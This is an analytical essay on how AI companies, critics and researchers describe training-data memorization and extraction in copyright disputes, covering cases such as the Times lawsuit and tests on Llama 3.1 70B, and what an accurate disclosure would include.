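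Whether the 2023 denials were honest depends on the audience. If OpenAI had told a newspaper's readers that ChatGPT does not keep a library of documents, the statement would have been defensible. But the Copyright Office was deciding whether copying a model could also mean copying the works it was trained on, so it needed to know whether anyone could extract those works from the weights.

Later tests give some support to OpenAI's 2025 statement, reported by MacRumors, about how it trains its models. Ahmed and colleagues recovered far less of *Harry Potter* from GPT-4.1 than from the other three systems they tested. OpenAI's statement would mislead only someone who took it to describe what the weights contain.

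### Blaming the prompt

In January 2024, OpenAI called the *New York Times*'s prompts "misuse" that was "not typical or allowed user activity." This is plausible as a description of how people use ChatGPT. Carlini and colleagues cite a report that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot rarely output memorized code in normal use, and did so mostly when the prompt contained long excerpts of very similar code.

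But the newspaper's prompts did not contain the text that ChatGPT produced. Cooper and Grimmelmann report that the prompts ranged from one sentence to several paragraphs, and that ChatGPT continued them with hundreds of words that differed from the articles in only a few places. Carlini and colleagues also warned in 2020 that models can output memorized text even when nobody is attacking them.

The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *Times* lawsuit against OpenAI with a comparison that attributes the model's output entirely to the prompt. He wrote that if you measure the right part of a toothpick precisely enough and convert the length into text, you can find that day's lead *Times* article. In his view, this makes the toothpick company no less guilty than OpenAI.

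The comparison fails because the instruction about where to measure would have to contain about as much information as the article. The toothpick would contribute nothing, and it could just as easily yield an article that nobody had written yet. A language model behaves very differently. In the tests on Llama 3.1 70B, the same kind of prompt that worked for books in its training data failed for a novel published later.

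### Overstatement by critics

Some critics say that a model contains the books it trained on. This is accurate for *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book in Llama 3.1 70B, but false for most of the 200 books that Cooper and colleagues tested, which the model had barely memorized. To be accurate, the claim has to specify the book and the model.

The Atlantic exaggerates when it calls a language model "essentially a huge database" of contexts and the tokens most likely to follow them. A model has no such entries to look up, and it can predict the next token in a context that never occurred in its training data. The magazine also writes that a judge "acknowledged" that Claude had memorized significant portions of books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup assumed this without finding that it was true. The article's main claim, that researchers have proved that copies exist in AI models, is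 defensible for the books the researchers recovered.

The article also compares models to lossy compression, which JPEG files use to store a slightly degraded version of a photograph. It reports that the Munich court made a similar comparison in the case about song lyrics. The analogy suits those lyrics, since ChatGPT could reproduce them, but it is misleading when applied to a whole training set. A JPEG file always produces an approximation of the original picture, while no known method recovers most of a model's training documents.

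Part of the confusion arises because every language model is, in a technical sense, a compressor. Software can use a model's predictions to shrink even text that the model never trained on, but restoring that text requires the separate compressed file. The weights contain nearly all of a text's information only if the model has memorized it. "Compressed archive" is therefore a fair description of how a model holds memorized texts, but not the rest of its training data.

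Researchers can overstate results too. Cooper quotes Liu and colleagues as writing that fine-tuning lets users extract substantial portions of books "with little effort," in copies that "could well substitute for the source works." The disputed figure of 85–90% does not support this, because it counts scattered fragments that may be in the wrong order. A user would need the book itself to find these fragments and arrange them.

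Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, objects to how lawyers on both sides use the extraction studies. One court filing argued that researchers had largely failed to extract expressive material, since only 109 of 175 million generated images were near-copies. Carlini says the filing should have cited 350,000, the number of captions the researchers tried, instead of 175 million. Even that would not give a rate for copyright purposes, because the researchers were looking for private information and did not try to recover as much art as possible.

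On the other side, Getty Images cited the same study accurately, but the researchers had not extracted any of Getty's pictures. Programmers suing over GitHub Copilot cited the finding that bigger models memorize more as evidence that the tool was increasingly likely to output their code. Carlini points out that the finding applies to models trained in the same way, so a new product will not necessarily memorize more. The court was not persuaded either, partly because the study did not concern the programmers' code.

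Carlini calls it "factually incorrect" to say that a model can't reproduce any of its training images. In March 2025, Carlini also thought that an author who said a model reproduced an entire book verbatim was probably wrong, though this was not technically impossible. Researchers have since recovered nearly all of several novels. A careful statement about memorization can become outdated within months, so it should name the model and give a date.

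### What an accurate statement would include

An accurate statement would give the share of the training data that testers could extract, describe the test, and identify the kinds of data most at risk. It would also specify whether they used the weights directly or a product with safeguards.

The description of the test matters because a model can do well by one definition of memorization and badly by another. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a US research organization, notes that some researchers compare outputs with training text, as Google does, while others use membership inference, which tests whether someone can tell that a text was in the training data.

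The statement should also make clear whether a figure is an estimate or a minimum. Carlini reports that some people cite the GPT-2 study as evidence that current models memorize only about 600 training examples out of billions. They mistake a minimum for a total, as Meta did with the 1% figure.

For Llama 3.1 70B, Meta could say that independent researchers, working without safeguards, could extract about 0.6% of random passages from a large collection of books. It could add that the model had memorized at least two famous novels almost completely, but most of the other books the researchers tested hardly at all. It could also say that its training against regurgitation does not protect versions of the model released without that training. This would take only a few sentences, and Meta could still argue that the weights are not legally a copy.

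Google and Meta already publish part of this information in technical reports, which give memorization rates for named models and describe the tests used. Google's rates are averages over a uniform sample, so a separate rate for repeated passages would be more useful to an author or a regulator than a more precise average.

Developers who say that a model contains no personal data have a stronger duty in the EU, where the European Data Protection Board expects them to document their extraction tests for regulators.

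Critics and researchers also have interests to disclose. Cooper warns that a growing share of research on AI and copyright comes from people with a personal stake in the lawsuits, and calls disclosure of funding and conflicts "a bare minimum." Lemley and Cooper disclose Lemley's past work for AI companies on the first page of their own article.
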